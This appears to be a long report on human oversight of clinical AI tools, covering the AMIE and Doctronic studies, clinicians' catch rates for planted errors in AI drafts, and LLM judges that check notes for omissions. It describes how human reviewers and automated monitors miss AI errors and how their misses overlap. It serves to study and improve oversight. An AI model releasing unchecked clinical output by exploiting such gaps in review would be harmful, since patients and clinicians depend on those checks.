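The doctors' edits clearly improved the drafts. It is less certain that the edited drafts were better than what doctors wrote themselves, because the difference was statistically significant only for referral letters in the main analysis. A single specialist rated each case, two of the five raters had written some of the simulated records, and the department had helped to develop the tool. A quality score also doesn't show how many serious errors remained.

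### A supervising clinician approves the AI's plan

An AI system can also interview the patient and propose a diagnosis and treatment, which a doctor must approve before the patient hears them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system. Guardrailed AMIE works in three steps:

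1. The system asks the patient about symptoms and medical history in a text chat, without giving a diagnosis or personal advice. A second AI component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice.
2. The system writes a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A doctor sees the note, the message and the full transcript on one screen, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

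A doctor can review an AI's chat with a patient afterwards instead of being present for it. In one study of this approach, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that physician associates, who work under a doctor's supervision, are expected to handle independently under British guidance. The actors went through each scenario three times: with the AI system AMIE, with a doctor in the early years of independent practice, and with a nurse practitioner or physician associate. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. More experienced doctors reviewed every case without knowing who or what had conducted the interview, and a third group of doctors rated the results.

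| Share of scenarios | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician associates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no personal medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the patient message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
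| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE did well, but reviewers' edits improved its diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. Raters also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases. Vedadi and colleagues, who hadn't trained the reviewers for the task, suggest that reviewers and raters judged the notes by different standards. A good first diagnosis also leaves less room for improvement. Reviewers did better with fabricated details. The researchers concluded from reading the edits that reviewers consistently corrected these, but the paper doesn't report what proportion they caught.

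Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing an AMIE case than doctors in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. Reviewers still found the editing mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long. They could only send the message or request a follow-up, and also wanted other options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

In this arrangement, no clinician checks AMIE's interview messages before the patient sees them. Raters found some advice in six of AMIE's 60 interviews, though none that was definitely personal medical advice. The reviewer also depends on the information that AMIE's questions elicit. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either group of clinicians, but the transcript may lack information about the rest. A patient with an emergency may also have to wait until a doctor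 opens the case.

The study shows that the arrangement can work in simulation, but not that AMIE is better than nurses or doctors in practice, because the clinicians were using an unfamiliar method designed around the AI. The patients were actors following scripts with known answers, the conversations were typed, and Google's parent company funded the work.

Closer supervision takes more of the doctor's time. Alan, a telehealth company, requires a GP to rate every reply from its chat system within 15 minutes, according to Vedadi and colleagues. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a doctor watched live as each of 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE. The doctor would stop the chat if someone was at risk of harm, the patient became very distressed, the conversation could cause clinical harm,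 or the patient asked to end it. This version of AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, and the doctor corrected any errors with the patient straight afterwards. The doctors never had to stop a chat, but with 100 patients the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Watching every chat occupies a doctor throughout, so it suits a trial better than routine use.

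### The AI comments on the clinician's decision

The clinician can also decide first and have the AI review the decision. The clinician sees the patient and records a diagnosis and plan. The system then assesses the same case and comments, and the clinician keeps or changes the decision. The AI's text never goes directly to the patient. Errors can still get through if the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, or if a bad comment leads the clinician to abandon a correct decision.

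In experiments, consulting AI has led doctors both to correct mistakes and to abandon correct answers. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in 35.4% to 47.2% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestions, but doctors who started with a correct one sometimes gave it up. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 43 US doctors answered written cases and then consulted a customised version of GPT-4. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the score went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

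### The system acts within a protocol and refers exceptions

Some systems act on routine cases themselves and send the rest to a clinician. In a pilot in Utah, software from Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. It verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, gathers medical information, checks for drug interactions, then either recommends renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 common drugs. The software can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment or renew controlled drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

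Once a prescription-renewal system is fully running, doctors review only the cases it refers to them. The main danger is that the software wrongly treats a case as routine and renews the prescription unchecked. In Utah, doctors initially approved every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

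Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would risk more wrong approvals, which this evidence can't measure well. Wrong approvals will become hard to spot once doctors stop checking them, whereas a doctor will still see every unnecessary referral. The figures also come from a small sample reviewed by the company's own doctors.

Agreement is also weaker evidence that the software is right if the doctor has the same incomplete information. The reviewers judged renewals on what the AI had gathered, so they could agree with a renewal even if a recent blood test gave reason to refuse it. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing record.

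Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to defend physician oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor approves every renewal in the first phase, but this answers the objection only until that phase ends. As a further check, pharmacists can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic doctor, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits.

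### Clinicians check a sample afterwards

In the last arrangement, the system's output goes straight into use, and clinicians later compare some of it with the record. Accounts of Utah's second phase differ. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of second-phase cases.

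When all output reaches patients unchecked, reviewing a small sample after release mainly measures errors. If the hypothetical hospital released its drafts unread and checked a random 10% afterwards, reviewers would read 2,000 of the 20,000 summaries. Even if they spotted every error in the sample, they would expect to find only five of the 50 serious errors, and GPs would already have received those summaries. The sample could still show whether the error rate had risen after a software update, so it is a useful addition to review before release but a poor replacement for it.

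### What the reviewer sees

A clinician needs to review each summary from the discharge tool before it is sent, because a GP may act on a wrong dose long before anyone checks a sample. The hospital can then design the review screen to make checking quicker and harder to skip.

Linking each sentence to its source saves the doctor from searching the record. Mrs Ellis's doctor could click on the false sentence about her kidneys and see only the abnormal test from the first day. Links can't show that the draft left out the nodule, so the screen should also list beside the draft every follow-up recommended in a scan report.

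The software can also mark missing, old or conflicting information. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a single-page screen that does this and places the supporting data next to each section. In a pilot with three doctors and 24 cases, the doctors changed only about 8% of the text but took about as long as when writing by hand, because they still had to verify all of it. If half the draft is marked, doctors will start to ignore the marks, and if only one sentence is marked, they may assume that someone has verified the rest.

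It seems sensible for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Before opening the draft, Mrs Ellis's doctor could note the medicine changes, outstanding tests and follow-up from memory and the record. A doctor who remembers the nodule would then notice that it is missing from the draft. These notes would also provide evidence of whether the AI changed the doctor's mind.

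There is only weak evidence that doctors make better decisions when they answer before consulting the AI. Everett and colleagues had 27 doctors consult the AI from the start and found that their overall score, 85%, was not significantly different from the 82% of those who answered first. The doctors who used the AI from the start did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The study used written cases that contained all the relevant facts, so the result may not apply to a discharge summary, where the doctor knows things that the draft leaves out.

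The AI's analysis also has to be independent of the doctor's. Doctors in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The prompt told the model to complete its own analysis before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues found signs that they influenced it anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this influence can help or harm. The software can prevent this influence by storing the doctor's answer and withholding it from the model until the model has finished its analysis.

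Finally, the hospital should avoid a single "approve" button that lets a doctor sign without reading. It would be better to ask for something the doctor can find only in the record, such as the date of the last kidney test, than to add tick boxes, which would only add clicks. These questions take time, so the hospital should limit them to the few details that could cause severe harm if wrong, and test whether they help doctors catch more errors.

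### Who reviews, and with what authority

ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already settled. To prevent this, a reviewer must be able to reject a draft and have a practical alternative. For the discharge tool, that means the doctor can discard the draft and write the summary by hand without asking a manager or missing a productivity target. The hospital should also record the rejections, because a rise in their number may be an early sign of a fault.

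The hospital also needs a named substitute for each reviewer, because shift patterns can keep information from reaching the person responsible. In the Boston study, junior doctors could report to any of several supervisors on a given day, so the researchers sent AMIE's transcript to the junior doctor rather than the supervisor who oversaw the final plan. On a ward, the doctor who treated Mrs Ellis may have gone home before her draft is ready. Her GP would then receive nothing while the draft waits in that doctor's inbox, or would receive an unchecked draft if the software releases it after a time limit.

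The substitute should be another doctor who treated the patient, since the tool's intended use requires one. That doctor may know the case less well and need longer to read the record. If no such doctor is available, the hospital has to either hold the draft, or change the task statement and test the new arrangement.

### The cost of 20,000 reviews

If a doctor spends three minutes checking each summary, the cost is:

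20,000 × 3 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours a year

That is about 2 hours 45 minutes a day across the hospital. If the doctors catch 40 of the 50 serious errors, they spend 25 hours for each one they catch.

Three minutes may not be enough for a clinician to review an AI draft. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimated that reading 248 AI notes would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each, but this covers only reading the drafts, which were short. *For the record*, a review of research on ambient scribes, gives an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulation. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds just to read and absorb a simulated GP record. Times for hospital records and discharge summaries will differ, but these figures give a rough range.

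| Basis for the estimate | Time per summary | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a short draft only | 45 seconds | 250 |
| The hospital's allowance | 3 minutes | 1,000 |
| Editing a draft in simulation | 4 minutes 30 seconds | 1,500 |
| Reading a whole simulated record | 7 minutes 8 seconds | 2,378 |

Suppose the tool saves four minutes of writing per summary, or 1,333 hours a year. If review takes three minutes per summary, or 1,000 hours a year, the hospital gains 333 hours. If review takes 4.5 minutes, the hospital loses 167 hours. Some of this review time is unavoidable, because a doctor who writes a summary by hand reads the record along the way. A doctor given a draft can skip that reading, but has to do it to review the draft carefully.

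Measured time savings are similarly small. In the Kyoto trial, doctors who edited drafts spent about 59 seconds less on each discharge summary, including review, than those who wrote from scratch. The true effect could be from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. Referral letters took about 53 seconds longer with a draft, though this difference could also be due to chance. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared emergency notes that the same 164 clinicians wrote with and without AI. Editing time was about the same, but clinicians finished the AI-assisted notes hours earlier because they started them sooner.

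HealthManagement (2026) argues that productivity claims overstate the gains when nobody measures the work of checking. A hospital that believes such a claim might remove the full 1,333 hours from its doctors' schedules. The doctors would still have to sign every summary, so they would check less. Medical Economics (2026) blames this kind of careless signing on schedules built on the assumption that the AI is right and on productivity targets that count the saved minutes twice.

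Experience with the tool adds to the pressure. On average, only one draft in 400 contains a serious error, so 45 seconds can seem enough to doctors who have checked hundreds without finding one. But if they read only the draft, all 30 missing follow-ups would get through, three times the hospital's limit of 10, even if doctors caught every other error.

The hospital should therefore schedule the 1,000 hours of review before it counts any savings, and then measure how long the checks take. If its other estimates are right, it can safely plan on saving 333 hours a year, a quarter of the estimate based on drafting time alone.

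## How many errors clinicians catch

With the fixed rules in place, the hypothetical hospital needs its doctors to catch 80% of serious errors. Most published experiments report lower rates. Doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and about half of the omissions in one study of document review. The catch rate determines how many errors get through:

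residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Without the fixed rules, 1% of the hospital's drafts contain a serious error. If doctors catch 60% of these errors, the residual error rate is:

0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.004

At 0.4% of 20,000 summaries, 80 of the 200 errors reach GPs, against a limit of 10. To stay within the limit with the same reviewers, the hospital would need a draft error rate of:

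0.0005 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.00125

The rate of serious errors in drafts would have to fall from 1% to 0.125%, or one in every 800 drafts. The table gives rounded figures for other catch rates, including the 50 errors that remain once the rules are in place.

| Catch rate | Released, from 200 errors | Released, from 50 errors | Highest draft error rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 150 | 38 | 0.067% |
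| 33% | 133 | 33 | 0.075% |
| 60% | 80 | 20 | 0.125% |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 0.25% |
| 95% | 10 | 3 | 1% |

### Experiments with planted errors

To measure a catch rate, researchers plant a known number of errors in the drafts. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with primary care physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. The rate was roughly the same for false statements and omissions. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the patient-safety researcher Raj Ratwani says that 75% of physicians miss an error in such a message. He concludes that a human reader isn't an adequate safeguard in all circumstances.

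*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of diagnosis by 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

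| Result over all six cases | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole drop in correct diagnoses came from the other three cases, physicians did about 29 points worse on those.

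Automation bias may not explain all of this drop, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and reasoned alone would also tend to score lower than a colleague who had seen the right answer. Separating the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice would require a third group working without AI. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.

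The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, about four times what the hypothetical hospital allows for a discharge summary. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they did worse.

### Evidence from notes and reports

Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bedi and colleagues that comes closer to the work of checking a discharge summary. Clinicians in that study had the source document beside them and found 50.4% of omissions. Fox and colleagues regard even this rate as an optimistic upper bound. At that rate, the hypothetical hospital's doctors would overlook about 15 of the 30 missing follow-ups that remain after the fixed rules, which exceeds the hospital's limit of 10 even without counting other kinds of error.

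In another study, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of omissions, but these were missing words, which a reader can often detect from the text alone. The best radiologist found 92% and the worst 42%, so a hospital's average catch rate would be a poor guide to the risk on a shift with a weak reviewer.

The best result for human review comes from speech recognition. *For the record* reports that clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, a reduction of about 88%. At that rate, about 25 of the hospital's original 200 errors would remain.

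Speech-recognition errors may also be easier to see. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic's scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a report that the patient was having no fun. Anyone who reads these sentences will question them. "Kidney function had returned to normal by discharge" would not look wrong if it were false. The clinic did catch a more plausible error, an instruction to continue chemotherapy in a cardiology note, but its examples can't include errors it missed.

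Little is known about how often clinicians catch errors in routine use. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that few researchers have compared real AI scribe drafts with the notes clinicians signed. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, found no study of whether trainee doctors catch errors in AI-drafted notes, although trainees appear to save the most time with AI scribes. In one evaluation at five academic centres, trainees saved 94 minutes per eight scheduled hours, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all users.

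### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

When researchers plant errors, they know how many there are, but a count of real errors depends on who looks for them. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study of 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. If the automated findings were all correct, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. But the automated reviewer may have flagged differences that no clinician would call errors.

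*One note in three* examined the output of three commercial scribes on the same 142 simulated or scripted consultations. It found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes, or 24.8% when it excluded invented identity details and dates, which a hospital's record system would normally supply. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, a kind of failure that an experimenter might not think to plant.

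Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of errors in three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, so an experiment that plants only wrong doses and invented results tests the less common kind of error. Planted omissions can also be unrealistic if they remove every mention of a fact. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they checked appeared in more than one place in the note. When they tried to remove a fact completely, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The rest usually failed because a trace survived or the note no longer read naturally. A real draft could leave a lung nodule out of the scan results but mention it near the end, where a busy GP might overlook it. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people catch this kind of error.

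Catch rates in experiments are probably inflated because participants know they are being studied, and a physician who finds one planted error will look harder for the next. The rates may also be lowered because the physicians have never met the patient, whereas a doctor who treated Mrs Ellis might remember the nodule. With both effects present, a hospital can't apply a simple correction to the published rates.

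### Why reviewers miss errors

AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns of vigilance decrement, in which people pay less attention over time when a system seldom fails. At the hypothetical hospital's rate of one faulty draft in 400, a doctor who signs two summaries a day on 200 days a year would receive one faulty draft a year on average. Qazi and colleagues' trial couldn't test what happens after months of correct drafts, because half of the altered group's cases contained an error.

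Work pressure makes errors easier to miss. AHRQ reports that people rely more on automation when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. Fatigue should have a similar effect, but a 75-minute experiment with six cases can't measure how many errors clinicians catch at the end of a night shift. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins told Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that AI assistance risks placing an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians.

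A draft also changes what the doctor looks for. According to AHRQ, people struggle to think past an obvious solution and examine a statement less closely when it fits what they already believe. Mrs Ellis received fluids, which often help the kidneys recover, so her doctor may expect a normal result, and the false sentence matches that expectation. Someone writing the summary from scratch would have to decide what to say about her kidneys, which would give them a reason to look for a test.

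The researcher Topaz, quoted in The Hospitalist, considers omissions harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still makes sense. In the study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught both kinds of error at similar rates, which seems to contradict this. The type of document may explain the difference. A doctor checking a reply can see from the patient's question what it should cover, but a discharge draft doesn't show what else is in the record.

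Noticing a possible error doesn't guarantee that a doctor will correct it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. The doctor can accept the tool's result, which may lead to a needless biopsy, or reject it, which means extra documentation and reassurance and a risk of blame if the tool was right. Correcting a dose in a discharge draft is much easier, so this problem should affect the hospital's summaries less than its diagnoses.

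### Loss of skill

A catch rate measured this year may not hold in five years if doctors lose the skills needed for review. Raka and colleagues use three terms for this risk: deskilling, when a doctor loses an ability through lack of practice; never-skilling, when a trainee doesn't acquire it; and mis-skilling, when a trainee learns the AI's mistakes as correct practice.

Raka and colleagues argue that doctors learn by writing. To write a discharge summary, a trainee has to decide what mattered during the stay, connect the events and justify the plan. A trainee who edits a fluent draft can skip much of this work. Psychologists have also found that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only review it. Heavy use of drafts could plausibly weaken clinical reasoning, but Raka and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether scribes have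 this effect.

Better software could conceal the problem. Suppose an update cuts the hospital's serious errors from 50 to 40 a year, while the doctors' catch rate falls from 80% to 70%. The number released would be:

before: 50 × (1 − 0.80) = 10

after: 40 × (1 − 0.70) = 12

The hospital would see better drafts and fewer corrections while more patients were at risk. To detect this, it has to repeatedly and directly measure the share of errors that clinicians catch.

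Raka and colleagues suggest that trainees learn to write notes before they start editing AI drafts, and then regularly write some notes without AI. This would also let the hospital keep discharging patients safely when the tool fails.

### Training, warnings and judging first

Training in how AI works doesn't appear to fully protect physicians from flawed AI advice. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had received 20 hours of training and still did worse when given flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, however, so the training may have reduced the harm.

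Raka and colleagues propose a more specific, but untested, form of practice. Trainees would correct simulated notes with planted errors, estimate how many they had caught, and then see the actual number. Trainees who were sure they had caught every error but had caught only half would have a concrete reason to check more carefully. Raka and colleagues also looked for public information on AI teaching at 25 leading US medical schools and found none that explicitly covered ambient scribes.

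The evidence for warnings is better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious planted errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from other developers. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on reasoning than physicians without the warnings (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

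The gain could be small or large because that interval is wide. The trial also combined two warnings, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three make the same error, the physician sees a reassuring light beside a wrong recommendation.

The evidence for asking doctors to record their own judgement first is weaker, because doing so made no significant difference to overall scores in the study by Everett and colleagues. Finding out whether it helps doctors catch omissions in discharge drafts would require a separate trial.

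### Automated second checks

A hospital can also use a second language model, which developers call an LLM judge, to compare each draft with the record and flag problems for the doctor. Fox and colleagues tested how well such judges detect omissions in visit notes. They corrected notes against transcripts of 112 consultations, then made 293 copies with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered.

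When the researchers compared a judge's scores for the correct and faulty copies, eight judge designs detected added or altered facts 79% to 94% of the time. They detected omissions only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Omissions are harder to detect because they leave no statement for the judge to check against the transcript.

In practice a judge sees only one note. Two designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of complete notes. Rewording the instructions and having the judge vote eight times did little to help. One judge already in commercial use was instructed not to count omissions as errors, and deleting that instruction didn't improve its detection. Hospitals should therefore ask suppliers whether they have a checker and what it looks for.

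The judge did better with a different task, in which it first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one appears in the note. This replaces a search for missing information with a series of comparisons.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact check in several steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Fact-by-fact check in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

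Even the better detector misses almost two-thirds of notes with an omission. In a smaller test, the multi-step method flagged none of the 33 cases where the missing fact still appeared in another part of the note. It also flagged only three of 20 notes with an added or altered fact. A hospital would need a separate checker for those errors.

Fox's company, Composo, runs judges of this kind, and the physician who checked samples of the results co-wrote the paper. With a simple scoring prompt, one GPT-family judge flagged 4.7% of the notes that had an omission, while a Gemini-family judge flagged 19.9% and raised fewer false alarms. The thresholds set on the test notes didn't carry over to notes from real scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own.

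If the single-request method performed equally well on the hypothetical hospital's discharge drafts, it would flag 11 of the 30 with a missing follow-up. It would also flag about 1,240 of the other drafts, so only about one flag in 110 would point to a missing follow-up. At two minutes per flag, doctors would spend about 42 hours a year on them. That is just under four hours for each of the 11, less than the 25 hours of ordinary review per error caught. But after dozens of false alarms, doctors may start to dismiss the flags without reading them.

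### When the checker and the doctor miss the same errors

Adding a second check helps only if it catches errors that the first would miss. Suppose an automated checker misses 20% of the 200 serious errors in the original drafts, and clinicians miss 40%. If their misses are independent, the number released is:

200 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 16

If the misses overlap as much as possible, clinicians also miss every one of the 40 errors that the checker misses:

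200 × 0.20 = 40

In the second case the doctors' review adds nothing, because the checker has already found every error they would catch. Both results exceed the hospital's limit of 10.

Software and people probably miss some of the same errors because certain errors are hard for both to catch. The next table, which uses invented figures, keeps the same overall miss rates but assumes that both are worse at catching missing follow-ups.

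| Error | Number | Missed by checker | Share missed by clinicians | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing follow-up | 60 | 33 | 63% | 21 |
| Wrong medicine detail or invented result | 140 | 7 | 30% | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 40% | 23 |

Within each row, the checker's misses and the doctors' misses are independent. The total is still 23, rather than the 16 that multiplying the two overall miss rates would give, because the errors that get past the checker are mostly the ones doctors find hardest to catch. Multiplying overall miss rates therefore tends to give too low a figure, so a hospital should measure each kind of error separately.

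Doctors may also check a draft less carefully if they know that software has already passed it. If their miss rate rises from 40% to 60%, the number of missed errors rises from 16 in the independent case to 24. The hospital should test doctors and software together, since separate tests can't detect this change in behaviour.

### Whether review is a safeguard or a formality

Toro-Tobon reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Some evidence suggests that clinicians do more than click "approve". *For the record* concludes from the speech-recognition results that human review makes a meaningful difference. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, in live pilots of AI-drafted replies, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to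 edit nearly all of those they used.

These edits show that clinicians read the drafts, but not that they caught the dangerous errors. A doctor can shorten a message and soften its tone but leave a wrong dose in place, so the number of edits is a poor measure of what share of errors clinicians catch.

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) made an early case against relying on review, arguing that human vigilance is unreliable. They suggest designing systems to support it. Toro-Tobon goes further, arguing that the clinician in the loop can't serve as a failsafe and that the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Toro-Tobon says the policy assumes that clinicians can reliably detect a complex system's errors while caring for patients.

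The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes two proposals from a scholar named Price. For now, Price proposes that hospitals should give reviewers clear, limited roles, with training and support. In the longer term, Price proposes that regulators and medical organisations should evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision by clinicians.

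The experiments support the critics' claim that review is unreliable, but even a 60% catch rate would stop 120 of the hospital's 200 serious errors. It is a mistake to approve a tool on the assumption that doctors will catch 95% of errors when nobody has measured their catch rate. Price's longer-term standard would remove this assumption by setting the catch rate in the formula to zero, so the drafts themselves would have to meet the hospital's limit of one serious error in 2,000. With its fixed rules, the tool makes one in 400, so its error rate would have to fall to a fifth of that before the hospital could release its summaries unread.

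## Testing on past and simulated cases

So far, the error rates in the hypothetical hospital's drafts have been assumptions. The hospital can measure them without putting patients at risk by running the tool on past hospital stays and comparing each draft with the record. Suppliers may instead offer a score on a medical exam or a public set of clinical questions, which is weak evidence of safety. The hospital's own test can also be misleading, especially if the sample is small or the people checking the drafts miss errors.

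### Exam scores

Current models answer nearly all exam-style questions correctly. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten AI systems 319 multiple-choice questions about treatment guidelines, and every system answered at least 311 correctly. The systems earned only 18% to 45% of the available points on a second test, which used 365 real laboratory reports with a little background on each patient and no stated question. For each report, they had to identify the problem, apply the right guidance and recommend a next step.

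Part of this gap comes from the marking. Systems could earn many of the points only by naming a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt didn't ask for one, so the low scores don't show that most of the advice was wrong. Still, the ten systems scored almost the same on the exam questions but differed widely on patient data. Rankings also changed with the task, and OpenEvidence came first on the laboratory reports but seventh on written scenarios that stated the question and supplied the relevant facts.

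Exam questions also don't test the tasks at which the discharge tool is most likely to fail. The question writer has already picked out the relevant facts, so the model never has to find a lung nodule in a long CT report. The model also chooses its answer from a list, so the exam can't detect omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in a test based on doctors' questions to specialists.

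### Accuracy and dangerous errors

An accuracy score counts a harmless wrong answer and a fatal one equally. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted dangerous errors separately. They put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and the researchers called choosing one of these a high-risk error. They called an answer confident if the model chose the same option nearly every time it was asked. The third column below is calculated from the first two.

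| Material given to the model | Correct | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers | Confident and dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |
| Evidence written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search gave more correct answers than the single search, but it also gave dangerous answers more often. High-risk errors rose by only about one question in 200, while confident and dangerous errors rose more, from 5.7% to 8.0%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the multi-step search without seeing the increase in dangerous errors.

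Accuracy still matters, because the largest gain in accuracy also brought the largest drop in dangerous errors. However, no hospital could reproduce that result, because the clinician already knew the right answers when writing the evidence.

Dangerous errors were also concentrated in a few questions. Without sources, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk answer on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 questions made up 7.5% of the test but produced at least a third of all high-risk errors. Every model would have looked safer on a test that happened to leave them out.

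### Choosing the cases

A hospital needs two sets of test cases. A random sample of recent stays measures how often the tool makes serious errors. A separate set of rare and difficult cases shows how it fails. If the hospital mixed the two, the resulting error rate would apply to neither its ordinary work nor its hardest cases.

The random sample should come from all stays that fit the tool's intended use, including those with untidy records, which people tend to leave out when they pick cases by hand. For NOHARM, for example, Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 requests from Stanford, searched for ones with enough detail and clinical significance, and ended with 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Specialists also adjusted the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of the cases. Selecting and editing cases this way makes the answers easier to mark, but the researchers warn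 against reading the harm rates as rates in real care.

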